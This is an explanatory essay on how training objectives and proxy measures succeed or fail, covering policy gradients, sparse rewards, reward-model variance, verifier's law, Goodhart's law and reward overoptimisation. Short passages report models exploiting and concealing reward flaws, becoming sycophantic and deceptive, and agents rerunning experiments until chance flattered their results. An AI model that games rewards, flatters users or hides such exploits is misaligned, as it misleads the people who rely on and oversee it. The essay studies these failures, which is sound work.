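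A surrogate that works for one measure can fail for a closely related one. Suppose the developer wants accuracy against an attacker who can shift every input by up to ε. No convex surrogate is consistent for all data under this measure. In one counterexample, all the inputs lie in a ball of radius ε and both labels are equally likely everywhere. The best a classifier can do is give the same answer throughout, which is wrong half the time. If f is instead a tiny positive number everywhere except at the centre, where it is a tiny negative number, an attacker can make every answer wrong by moving inputs to the centre or away from it. Yet the surrogate loss is almost at its minimum, because f is close to zero everywhere. Frank considers such data atypical, and some non-convex losses avoid the problem, but a developer who replaces one measure with another has to check that the replacement is sound.

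### A gradient from one number per answer

Often there is no natural surrogate. For example, when a language model writes a computer program, it picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, and a checker runs the program and returns 1 if it passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The model can still be trained on this score because its probabilities are differentiable, even though the checker and the random choice of tokens are not.

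Let p_θ(y) be the probability that a model with parameters θ produces the output y, and let r(y) be the *reward*, the number that the output receives. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(y) × r(y)

where the sum covers every possible output. The reward for a given output doesn't depend on the parameters, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ r(y) × ∇p_θ(y)

Nobody could compute this, because there are far too many possible outputs. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, which means that ∇p = p × ∇log p. Substituting this gives

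∇J = Σ p_θ(y) × r(y) × ∇log p_θ(y) = E[r(y) × ∇log p_θ(y)]

The gradient of the expected reward is an average over outputs the model produces, so the developer can estimate it by sampling N outputs, scoring each one, and averaging r(y) × ∇log p_θ(y). A step in this direction makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. The log-probability of a text is easy to differentiate because it is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

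Statisticians call ∇log p the score function and this method the *score-function estimator*. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists its other names, including REINFORCE, which Williams gave it in 1992. It is the basis of *policy gradient* methods in reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Its main advantage, as *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) explains, is that neither the reward nor the output has to be differentiable. The reward can therefore come from any procedure that returns a number.

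The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. One remedy uses the fact that the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, so the average score is zero:

Σ p_θ(y) × ∇log p_θ(y) = Σ ∇p_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0

Subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and a good baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. Developers often sample a group of answers to the same problem and use their average reward as the baseline, so that training favours the answers that did better than average. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the estimate is zero.

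### Success once in a hundred million attempts

The derivation seems to vindicate Wei, since it makes no demands on the measure. A small example shows what is missing. Suppose a model succeeds with probability p, and a single parameter s, called a *logit*, determines that probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward is p. The score is 1 − p for a success and −p for a failure. A failure contributes nothing because its reward is zero, so the expected gradient is

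p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0 = p(1 − p)

The table shows this for four starting points. The last column assumes a step size of 1 and exact gradients, as if the developer had unlimited samples.

| Chance of success | Gradient | Chance of any success in 1,000 attempts | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | almost 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | almost 100% | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 99.996% | 110 |
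| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00000001 | 0.001% | 100 million |

A perfect measure of success can be useless for training if the model almost never succeeds. If it succeeds once in a hundred million attempts, the exact gradient is so small that training would take 100 million steps. In practice, almost every batch of 1,000 attempts would contain no success, so the developer's estimate of the gradient would be exactly zero.

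The small gradient depends partly on the choice of objective. If a person shows the model a correct answer and training raises log p instead of p, the gradient is 1 − p, which is close to 1, and about 20 steps are enough. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximizing log p even when nobody can supply the answer, which gives rare successes more weight. *RL2ML* (2026) gives an estimator that averages the score over only the successful attempts and is zero when there are none. With 1,000 attempts per step and p = 10⁻⁸, the expected gradient is a thousand times larger than when training raises p, but on average 99,999 of every 100,000 steps still have no successful attempts and give a gradient of zero.

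*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that failed this way. The reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model and every attempt in every group failed.

If a model solves a problem with probability p and the reward is pass-or-fail, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. *Prompt replay* (2026) and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) both conclude that a model learns fastest from problems it solves about half the time. It learns almost nothing from problems it always solves, but it has little left to learn from those.

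### When all the answers are equally bad

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar result for language models and for rewards of any kind. For each input,

size of gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of reward)^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the output, γ reflects how strongly the parameters affect the network's logits, and the standard deviation is taken over the model's own outputs. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so a model whose answers are all equally bad gets almost no gradient, however much it could improve.

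They then looked for this in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-writing datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, which are very small by current standards. Three of the datasets contained many inputs whose rewards were low on average and barely varied. On these inputs the model often just continued the text it was given instead of doing the task, so its answers all scored about equally badly. On one of the three, NarrativeQA, the correlation between how much an input's reward initially varied and how much it changed in training was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for *supervised* training, in which the model learns from correct answers.

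Poor sampling might have produced the same pattern, since a model can't learn from good answers it never samples. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few possible labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label. For some examples, the network had already learned to give the rewarded label a low probability. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly.

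On NarrativeQA, the default settings achieved a reward of 0.10, and neither a higher learning rate nor two ways of making the model's outputs more random improved on that. A round of supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.54. On some datasets, a shorter round with correct answers for 1% of the inputs and 40% of the usual training steps gave 96% of the reward that a full round did.

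### Partial credit and easier problems

A developer who has no correct answers to show the model can change the measure so that it gives different failures different scores. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried this on puzzles adapted from a 2010 computer game, which the model had to solve by writing programs in a language invented for the study. The model, Qwen3-4B, solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. When only programs that passed every test earned a reward, training made no progress.

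Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Partial credit had taught the model to pass some tests, but not to solve the puzzles. When they went back to the strict reward, however, the model could now occasionally produce full solutions. For about 450 steps fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, and then the rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. Partial credit was useful mainly because it got the model to the point where it could learn from the strict reward.

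The form of partial credit matters too. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model the list of connections in a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. The model had to find the path from the centre to a given endpoint, and it never succeeded. Three methods meant to help when rewards are rare, by judging intermediate steps or encouraging varied answers, left the success rate at zero. One of them judged each step by whether a stronger helper model could finish the task from there. About 50% of the steps received a useful-looking signal when the helper could solve 65% of the problems, and about 60% did when it could solve 85%, but in both cases the small model's answers often degenerated into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers worked too differently from the small model.

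Mixing in easier problems, with five branches of five points, worked without any change to the reward. The model learned to solve these and then solved the hard ones. But not every easy problem helps. With only two branches, the model learned to try two branches and give up. With branches of only two points, it learned to look up the answer directly instead of searching. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half.

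### A perfectly accurate reward that teaches slowly

Developers have no checker to run for qualities such as helpfulness, so they train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its output as the reward. They usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) shows that accuracy alone isn't enough to judge a reward model.

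A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its rewards, while the gradient also depends on the distances between them. Suppose a language model nearly always writes one of three answers, and a reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The reward model gives 1 to an excellent answer and 0 to a terrible one, but the language model practically never writes either. The ranking may be perfect, but the language model gets almost no signal about the answers it usually produces. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to (reward variance)^(−1/3). They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow in cases where training would be fast with a reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but gives one good answer a much higher reward than everything else.

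To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Collecting human judgements is expensive, so they used a high-quality reward model in place of the true human preference. They trained five other reward models to imitate this one, using different mixtures of answer pairs from the language model and from an existing dataset. They also made a version of the true reward that ranked answers the same way but gave them scores that were closer together, and they put all the rewards on a common scale.

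| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, trained on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Imitation, trained half on its own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Imitation, trained on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with less separation | 0.111 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with less separation improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. More surprisingly, in the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imitation of the true reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as the gains from imitations levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

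After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from only seven reward functions, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is no reason to prefer inaccurate rewards. In another experiment with four publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. Which of the four worked best depended on the language model, so a developer can't rely on a single leaderboard to choose a reward model.

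Variance matters because of how policy gradients use the reward. If a developer instead samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, only the order of the rewards counts, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Does recognising good answers let one find them?

Steinhardt, posting as jsteinhardt on the forum LessWrong, debated with Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, whether an AI system could learn to propose good plans if nearly all the plans it came up with were bad. Steinhardt didn't see why it should matter much whether 1% of plans were good or 0.00000001%. Picking out one plan in a hundred takes about 7 bits of information, and picking out one in ten billion takes about 33, which he did not consider a difference in kind. He proposed training a network to imitate human judgements of plans and then using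 that network as the reward.

Habryka asked how this would work if judging each plan took ten hours of thinking about its consequences. Finding one good plan would mean judging about 10⁸ plans, which would take some 100,000 years. The percentage they were discussing actually means one plan in 10¹⁰, which would take over 11 million years. He also doubted that good plans were rare only by chance. A system might produce bad plans for a structural reason, in which case occasional lucky successes would not show it how to produce good ones reliably.

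Steinhardt answered that the argument would hold if people could only label plans good or bad, but in practice they can also compare plans. In earlier research, people had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by watching pairs of clips and saying which looked more like a backflip. The robot would have had great trouble learning if they could only have said whether a clip showed a successful one. People could also point out which part of a plan was bad, and an advanced AI system might predict their approval without having seen an approved example.

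A combination lock shows how much comparisons can help. An eight-digit lock has 10⁸ combinations, so someone who learns only whether it has opened will need 50 million guesses on average. At ten hours a guess, that is 57,000 years. If they could instead learn which of two guesses has more correct digits, or that the two are tied, they could change one digit at a time and finish within 72 comparisons, or 30 days.

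Habryka granted that comparisons would help but objected that they changed the problem, and he still didn't expect anyone to get 33 bits at ten hours per judgement. Steinhardt conceded that 33 bits was far too optimistic and that the real figure was more likely between 1,000 and 100,000, but he saw no reason why progress should hit a fundamental obstacle after the first hundred. He restated his claim more carefully, writing that for the large majority of machine learning problems, "once you can distinguish good answers you can find good answers", given enough engineering work. Habryka replied that safe planning might not be that sort of problem.

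The disagreement is largely about whether failures contain information. In the backflip experiment they did, because a half-turn is a step towards a full turn. Habryka's best counterexample is reversing a hash function, a calculation that scrambles its input. Anyone can instantly check whether a proposed input gives the right output, but cryptographers design these functions so that a nearly right output is no evidence that the input is close, so comparing failures doesn't help. Steinhardt's claim is plausible wherever people can recognise a better failure, and the experiments with partial credit support it. Those experiments also show that the comparisons have to lead towards the goal, and someone judging plans can't assume that they do.

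### Verifier's law

Wei makes a bolder claim than Steinhardt. His *verifier's law* holds that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes only seconds.
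3. Many solutions can be checked at the same time.
4. The result of the check is closely correlated with the quality of the solution.
5. Solutions to the same problem can be ranked from better to worse.

Wei's example is the geometry problem of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. It has all five properties, and it suits Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that makes many guesses and improves on the best. Wei also points out that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing for it. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good tests do much the same for a program.

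As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. But he also says that benchmarks without these properties would have trouble becoming popular. The popular benchmarks therefore include hardly any tasks that are hard to verify, so they can't show whether AI does worse on such tasks.

Wei treats the fifth property as easy to supply, because averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems gives a continuous score. This helps if the model already solves some of the problems, as with the mixture of easy and hard star networks, but the average is zero if it solves none. The puzzles that Sun and colleagues used had the first four properties, and training still failed until they added partial credit. Reversing a hash function also has the first four. So the fifth property, the ability to rank failures, matters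 more than its place at the end of the list suggests, unless the model already succeeds sometimes. Wei's law doesn't account for whether it does, which depends on the model as well as the task.

### When checking is harder than producing

The law also applies only to tasks that someone can check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that checking a solution is not generally easier than producing one. His counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops. He attributes the common assumption that checking is easier, as it is with a sudoku, to computer scientists' experience with NP problems, which are, roughly, defined by having solutions that are easy to check.

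Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a checker doesn't have to decide every case. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches, he can ask for a taller one instead of measuring it. Likewise, he can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. In training, a developer could do the same by rewarding only programs that stop within a million steps. This rule is easy to check and never rewards a program that runs forever, though it excludes some that would have stopped later.

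Wentworth answered that checking becomes difficult when the producer may be trying to deceive the checker, who then has to be ready for any input. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, he said, only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. Christiano agreed about the software but thought it mattered less than it seems. A security flaw may be very hard to find, but once someone points it out, others can usually confirm it, for instance by carrying out the attack. One AI system could therefore search for flaws in another's work while people judge only the flaws it reports. But as another commenter pointed out, confirming flaws one at a time never shows that none are left.

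In training, a developer can often reward evidence of a fault more reliably than the absence of one. Christiano's approach gives a usable signal as long as the search for flaws is good. But a developer who rewards software because nobody has found a flaw in it is rewarding a lack of known flaws rather than security.

### Product experiments as noisy steps

Some checks are unreliable because they are slow or noisy. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which is quick to invent but takes years to evaluate. Companies have the same difficulty when they test product changes, because they care about effects over years but run experiments for weeks. In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, Ting and Hung (2025), from Meta, treat a long series of such experiments as a form of gradient descent. Each experiment estimates whether a small change improves the metric, and the company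 keeps the change if the result looks good enough, without ever computing a gradient.

In their model, a product has one adjustable setting x, and its true value to the company is

best possible value − ½ × k × x²

where k is a constant, so the ideal setting is x = 0. Each experiment tries moving x up or down by 1 and measures the effect with standard error σ. The company adopts the change if the measured effect is more than c standard errors above zero. When the noise is large compared with the effect, x moves towards zero by an average of

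k × φ(c) × x / σ

per experiment, where φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c. It also wanders at random, because the company sometimes adopts a change that only looked good. Doubling the noise doubles the number of experiments it takes to get near the ideal setting, and it also doubles the average loss of value once x has settled down.

The best threshold depends on how far the current setting is from the ideal one. A simulation that began far from the ideal took twice as long to converge with a 5% false-positive threshold as with a 40% one. According to the long-run formula, though, the stricter threshold eventually leads to only about half the loss. So a company should accept weak evidence for changes to a new product and demand stronger evidence as the product matures.

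Now suppose the company can use another metric that is more precise but biased, so that it is highest at x = μ instead of at zero. Let V be the long-run variance of x under the original metric, and suppose the new metric improves the ratio of signal to noise by a factor γ. The long-run loss is

½ × k × V with the original metric

½ × k × (μ² + V/γ) with the biased one

If V is 100, γ is 2 and μ is 5, the biased metric reduces the loss from 100 to 25 + 50 = 75. If μ is 10, it increases the loss by half. If more precise experiments lower V to 16, a bias of 5 makes the loss about twice as large as it would be with the original metric. The loss grows with the square of the bias but only in proportion to the noise, so Ting and Hung recommend paying more attention to bias as a system approaches its best setting.

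The same reasoning applies to a developer who tries small changes to a model and keeps those that raise a benchmark score. An unbiased score that is mostly noise may be a worse guide than a precise score that is slightly biased. Razin and colleagues found something similar for reward models, where training on an imitation of the true reward led to faster improvement at first than training on the true reward itself.

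Ting and Hung's argument is purely mathematical, uses one setting and a simple curve, and leaves open how to make the choice in practice. The main difficulty is that nobody knows μ without measuring the true goal, and the biased metric is attractive because the true goal is hard to measure. The model also keeps μ fixed however long the experiments go on, whereas a real proxy can diverge further from the goal the harder people optimize for it.

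## What happens to a measure under optimisation pressure

In Ting and Hung's model, a proxy's bias stays the same however long a company optimises for it. In practice, the link between a measured quantity and the goal can weaken under *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly training, selection or competition pushes that quantity upward. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law*, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is false for much of machine learning if taken literally, since developers have made models far more useful by optimising losses and rewards. It is harder to work out when optimisation will break the link between a measure and the goal.

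### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can destroy the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The mechanisms often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart arises because anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck. A developer who picks the best of many models on one test set will tend to overestimate the winner, just as the best of 100 sets of random answers scored about 54% on yes-or-no questions. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with an inexact measure. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest form to beat, because a developer who knows roughly how noisy the score is can correct for it with Bayes' rule.

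*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between a measure and its target. Suppose the true quality of an answer is 4x − x², where x is the number of examples it contains, and raters have seen only answers with zero or one example. A reward model that fits a straight line to their ratings gives a score of 3x. An answer with five examples then earns a reward of 15, although its true quality is −5, worse than an answer with none. A measuring instrument can also stop working at extremes, as a wind gauge can in winds stronger than it was built for.

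*Causal* Goodhart occurs when raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal because the two were correlated without the proxy causing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Training then produces longer answers that are no more informative. In a cruder version, someone changes the measurement itself, as when a teacher alters grades.

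In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to deliberately manipulate a reward model, but warned that their results might not hold for models that could. By 2026, the agents in Epoch's experiment were repeating nearly identical training runs until chance made their methods look better.

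### Light tails and heavy tails

Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the regressional case is

M = G + E

where M is the proxy, G the goal and E an error. How well strong selection works depends on the *tails* of the error, that is, on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

To see why, suppose G is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and E is independent of G. The table compares three kinds of error. The probability of a large exponential error falls by a constant factor with each equal increase in its size, while that of a large power-law error falls much more slowly (its density here is proportional to 1/(1 + e²)²). All three have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71 in every column.

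| Proxy score | Average goal, bell-curve error | Average goal, exponential error | Average goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.41 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 8.00 | 1.41 | 0.25 |

A higher score always means a better result on average if the measure's errors follow a bell curve. With power-law errors, selecting for moderately high scores helps, but a candidate that scores 16 is barely better than one picked at random.

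The numbers follow from a short formula. If f is the density of the error, integration by parts gives

E[G | M = m] = E[s(E) | M = m], where s(e) = −f′(e) / f(e)

The function s(e) is the proportional rate at which errors become rarer at size e. For bell-curve errors, s(e) = e, so the goal and the error each account for half of the score on average. For positive exponential errors, s(e) is always √2 (about 1.41), and the average goal can't rise above √2. For power-law errors, s(e) = 4e / (1 + e²), which is roughly 4/e when e is large, so the average goal falls towards zero as the score rises.

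A very high score requires a very good candidate, a very large error, or some combination of the two. With power-law errors, an error above 8 occurs about four times in 10,000, and a goal value above 8 occurs less than once in a quadrillion, so nearly every score that high is due to error. A developer who inspects 1,000 ordinary outputs will probably see no error this large, but a search through a million outputs will find about 400.

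El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the law depends critically on these tails. They call it *weak* when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and *strong* when it harms the goal. In the model above, keeping only candidates who score above some threshold never lowers the average goal below that of random choice, because the error is independent of the goal. Harm requires the error and the goal to be connected, as when flattery raises an answer's score and also displaces accurate content. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory without the independence assumption.

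### A geometric explanation and a stopping rule

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* how the goal can rise at first and then fall even if the error is not random. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. For any policy, we can calculate how often the agent takes each action in each state, counting later steps less than earlier ones. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, and the points that policies can reach form a *polytope*, a solid with flat sides and sharp corners.

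The expected reward is the sum of each action's frequency times its reward. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space, and a policy gets more reward the further its point lies in that direction. If the directions of the true reward and the proxy are less than 90 degrees apart, a policy that starts inside the polytope and moves straight along the proxy's direction will improve on both.

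Eventually the policy reaches a side. It can still raise the proxy by sliding along the side, but this changes its direction. Suppose the proxy points due east and the true reward points 40 degrees north of east. Each unit of movement east adds 0.77 to the true reward. If the side runs 60 degrees south of east, each unit of movement along it still adds 0.5 to the proxy but lowers the true reward by 0.17, because the new direction is 100 degrees from that of the true reward.

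A developer who doesn't know the true reward may still know that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy. If the current direction makes an angle α with the proxy, its angle with the true reward is at most α + θ, so the true reward can't fall while

α + θ ≤ 90°

The early-stopping rule is to stop when this condition fails. In the example, θ is 40 degrees, so the developer stops at the wall, where α would become 60. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that progress on the proxy slows with each change of direction along the steepest path. This means that α only grows, so once the condition has failed, it will not hold again.

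The guarantee can mean forgoing gains in the true reward. If the true reward had pointed 40 degrees south of east instead, sliding along the wall would have added 0.94 per unit, and the rule would have forgone this gain. The developer also needs a value for θ, which requires some knowledge of the true reward. Finally, the proof assumes that training follows the steepest path, which real algorithms do only roughly.

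Karwowski and colleagues generated random pairs of true and proxy rewards for small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, and increased the optimisation pressure in steps. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure is specific to their mix of environments, the largest of which had 512 states, and can't be applied to language models.

### Measured curves for reward models

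Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Like Razin and colleagues after them, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human preferences and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold model's score. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

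They expressed the pressure as a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

d × (α − β × d) when choosing the best of several answers

d × (α − β × ln d) when training with reinforcement learning

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. With the best-of-several method, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary of the results, the decline was less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data. A developer can't determine the best stopping point from the proxy score alone, because finding α and β requires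 the gold score, which in ordinary training means collecting more human judgements.

Later work fits the same pattern. When Razin and colleagues trained a language model on proxies for a true reward in 2025, the gains levelled off and sometimes reversed. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth cites a 2025 study by Williams and colleagues as evidence that models trained on users' feedback become sycophantic and deceptive because users like such behaviour. He also cites another study, by Chen and colleagues, in which models exploited flaws in the reward for coding and problem-solving and concealed this. Concealment makes the problem worse than in Gao's experiments, since a reader of the model's reasoning may not notice that the proxy has failed.

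### Training does not fully achieve even a correct objective

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that even a perfect measure would not be enough. They use the term *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* for the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective, and they divide the gap between the trained model and the best possible one into three parts.

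Suppose the lowest loss any function could achieve on new cases is 0.10. The best network of the chosen size might achieve 0.12, and the difference of 0.02 is the *approximation error*. The developer can't find that network, because the training data are only a sample. The network that fits the sample best might have a loss of 0.17 on new cases, which adds an *estimation error* of 0.05. Training stops before it finds the best-fitting network, and the resulting difference in loss is the *optimisation error*.

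Estimation error matters most for behaviour because the sample may contain misleading patterns. A network trained to recognise insects in natural photographs may associate them with leaves and fail when the background is different. A widely used model can also change the world its training data came from, as when a recommendation system alters what its users like.

Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative, but the optimisation error can be. A network that stops short of the best fit to the sample may do better on new cases, with an error of, say, 0.15 instead of 0.17, which is one reason developers stop training early. The total can't be negative, though, and in practice is almost never zero, so their conclusion about the assumption stands.

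The argument they build on it is less secure. They argue that developers can't specify human intentions exactly either, and that nobody can tell harmless gaps from those that grow disastrous under strong optimisation or locate the breaking point in advance. They therefore call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. But a gap of 0.05 in average loss may have trivial or terrible consequences, depending on which cases the model gets wrong. Being unable to tell which kind of gap a model has is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that gaps are disastrous by default.

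### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

Some models of proxies predict a bad outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed one in 2020, which Neth examines in detail. In this model, the world has several features, and more of each is better, but resources are limited. The proxy depends on only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation reaches the proxy's maximum, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were any higher, lowering it would free resources to increase a measured feature and raise the proxy further.

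Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best possible state is x = y = 3.32, with a value of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness, x, and maximises it ends up with x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a value of 4.25. If they started at (3, 3), where the value was 6, they lose 1.75. If they started at (2, 2), where the value was 4, they still gain 0.25 despite maximising only happiness.

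So the theorem alone doesn't show that optimising a proxy does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to close this gap with a condition called Compactness. It requires that, ignoring the lower limits on features, the states that the resource constraint allows and that are at least as good as any given level form a closed and bounded set. Neth objects that this is too weak, because it implies harm only if the omitted features could fall far enough. In the example, Compactness holds, yet the person who starts at (2, 2) still gains. He also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any value function with a lower bound, and a proxy can do harm under such a function too.

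Neth is not defending proxies. He replaces Compactness with two conditions that he thinks make the pessimistic conclusion more robust:

- *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never gives the best result.
- *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that any state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually does more harm than doing nothing.

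The starting point (3, 3) meets the second condition, but (2, 2) doesn't. Actual Balance nearly assumes what it is meant to prove, since the theorem already establishes where optimisation ends and the condition adds that this end is worse than the start. It is still useful because it gives people a specific question to ask about a proxy: does it omit anything whose complete loss no gain elsewhere could make up for? Correctness is one example when a developer rewards only a program's speed.

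The results concern the long run and don't show when the harm begins. They also assume that optimisation controls everything and that every feature competes for the same resources. Karwowski and colleagues' experiments didn't have this structure, and the true reward usually didn't fall in them.

Neth considers several remedies. One is to change the proxy as optimisation proceeds. He therefore defends critics of AI who "move the goalposts", because a benchmark is only a proxy for intelligence and people should revise it once they see its flaws. Another remedy is to stop optimising whenever things get worse. This requires less knowledge than Karwowski's rule, because nobody has to estimate an angle. But someone has to notice that true value is falling, and the damage may be delayed or have another cause.

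### Correlation and matching

Correlation with the target isn't enough to justify trusting a surrogate, though people often defend surrogates this way. In the table of tails above, the correlation was 0.71 in every column, but the results of strong selection had little in common. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, the abstract of a talk at ICML 2026, argues that trust in a surrogate depends on a causal relationship instead. Further improvements in the surrogate must still bring improvements in the target as the pressure increases.

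The talk's example is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine. When the load increases, the engine slows, and two spinning weights sink and open a valve that admits more steam. This feedback matches the supply of steam to the demand. A developer who optimises a surrogate is trying to set up a similar match, in which each improvement in the surrogate produces a corresponding improvement in the target. The optimisation stops being useful when this match fails.

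The governor also shows how little past data can reveal about the failure. Once the valve is fully open, a heavier load brings no more steam, but records from years of lighter loads would show a near-perfect correlation between supply and demand and no sign of this limit. Someone who knew how the valve worked could predict it. Nobody understands the mechanism of a reward model that well, so the practical course is to raise the surrogate a little, measure the target again and repeat. This requires a new measurement of the target each time, which the surrogate was meant to avoid.

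### Will AI favour what is easy to measure?

Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that if proxies omit whatever people can't measure, AI may make the world better at pursuing measurable goals and relatively worse at pursuing the rest. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, because persuasion shows up quickly in what the person says. Wei's verifier's law, that AI progresses fastest where people can check the results, has the same implication. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) adds that current business practices and the online environment make such failures worse. If so, part of the bias toward measurable goals comes from the companies that choose the metrics, not from the technology.

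Training a network on human judgements, as Steinhardt proposes, would supply some of the missing measures. But the network would itself be a proxy, and Gao's curves show that optimising too hard against such a proxy worsens performance on the measure it stands in for.

Pretraining is a better counterexample to the worry about measurable goals. The loss for predicting text contains no term for explaining an idea clearly or translating a poem, yet models trained on it learned to do both. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes other AI methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Optimising an easily measured quantity can evidently produce abilities that nobody measured. Developers still have to direct those abilities towards a purpose, and the worry applies again at that stage.

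### Perplexity as a speed limit

Pachocki's essay, published on 22 November 2026, also proposed a new use for the pretraining loss. AI companies could agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and refuse to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

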